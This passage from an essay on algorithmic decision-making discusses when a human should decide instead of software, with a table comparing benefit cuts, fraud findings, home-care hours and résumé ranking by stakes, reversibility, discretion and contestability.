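In the arrangement in the table's second row, AI screens first and a person never sees the applications it rejects, so the human decision does nothing for a wrongly rejected applicant. Participants valued this arrangement almost as much as one in which a person sees every application. Two other studies, which *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) summarises, found that applicants reacted better to an employer when a manager reviewed AI rejections. People's preference for a human role is a good reason to offer one, but it doesn't show that the role works as a safeguard, because an employer could gain the same goodwill with a review that changes nothing.

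### Where to draw the line

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues would demand more justification when the consequences are severe, when a government makes the decision, when the person can't go elsewhere, and when the decision imposes a burden, such as detention, rather than offering an opportunity. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes considering how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it could do. Huq bases his limits on what software can do, and would exclude it from decisions where there is nothing suitable to predict and from those that call for moral judgement.

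None of these lists includes whether a decision can be undone, which should be a separate criterion. England's students got better grades within four days, but by then thousands had lost their first-choice university place. Disabled people in Arkansas who won back their hours of care could not recover the weeks they had gone without it.

Applied to the same decisions, the tests do not always agree.

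| Decision | Stakes | Can anyone undo it? | Does it need discretion? | Can the person contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a benefit because records don't match | High | Not fully, if the rent goes unpaid | Little, if the records are right | Yes, with specific reasons |
| Finding that a claimant committed fraud | Very high | Only in part | A lot, because fraud requires intent | Only if she hears of it in time |
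| Setting hours of home care | Very high | No, for care already missed | Some, because needs vary | Only if she can see her scores |
| Ranking résumés for a job | Low for one job, high if most employers use the same tool | Rarely, once someone else has the job | Some | Rarely, because she may not know software ranked her |

Fraud findings are the clearest case for a human decision, and Michigan's software failed every test. Résumé ranking is the hardest case to judge. It distributes an opportunity, and applicants can usually try another employer, so it would get lighter scrutiny under Wang and colleagues' factors, but rejected applicants have almost no way to contest the result.

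The stakes alone are a poor guide to whether a person must make a decision. Deciding whether a family's income is below a limit matters a great deal to the family, but a program can do it well if the data are right, and a slow caseworker can do harm. Whether people can contest the result is a more useful criterion, because an agency can make that easier by giving specific reasons and continuing payments until the appeal. Accuracy mainly affects another criterion, how uncertain the decision is. A better model makes a wrongful fraud finding less likely, but it doesn't make the accusation less serious or give the accused a way to answer it.

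California's law on denying medical care suggests a compromise in which software may approve a request but only a person may deny it. The same rule would suit many benefits, because quick approval helps the claimant and a mistaken approval costs the agency money. It would not work for jobs or university places, because accepting one applicant means rejecting another.
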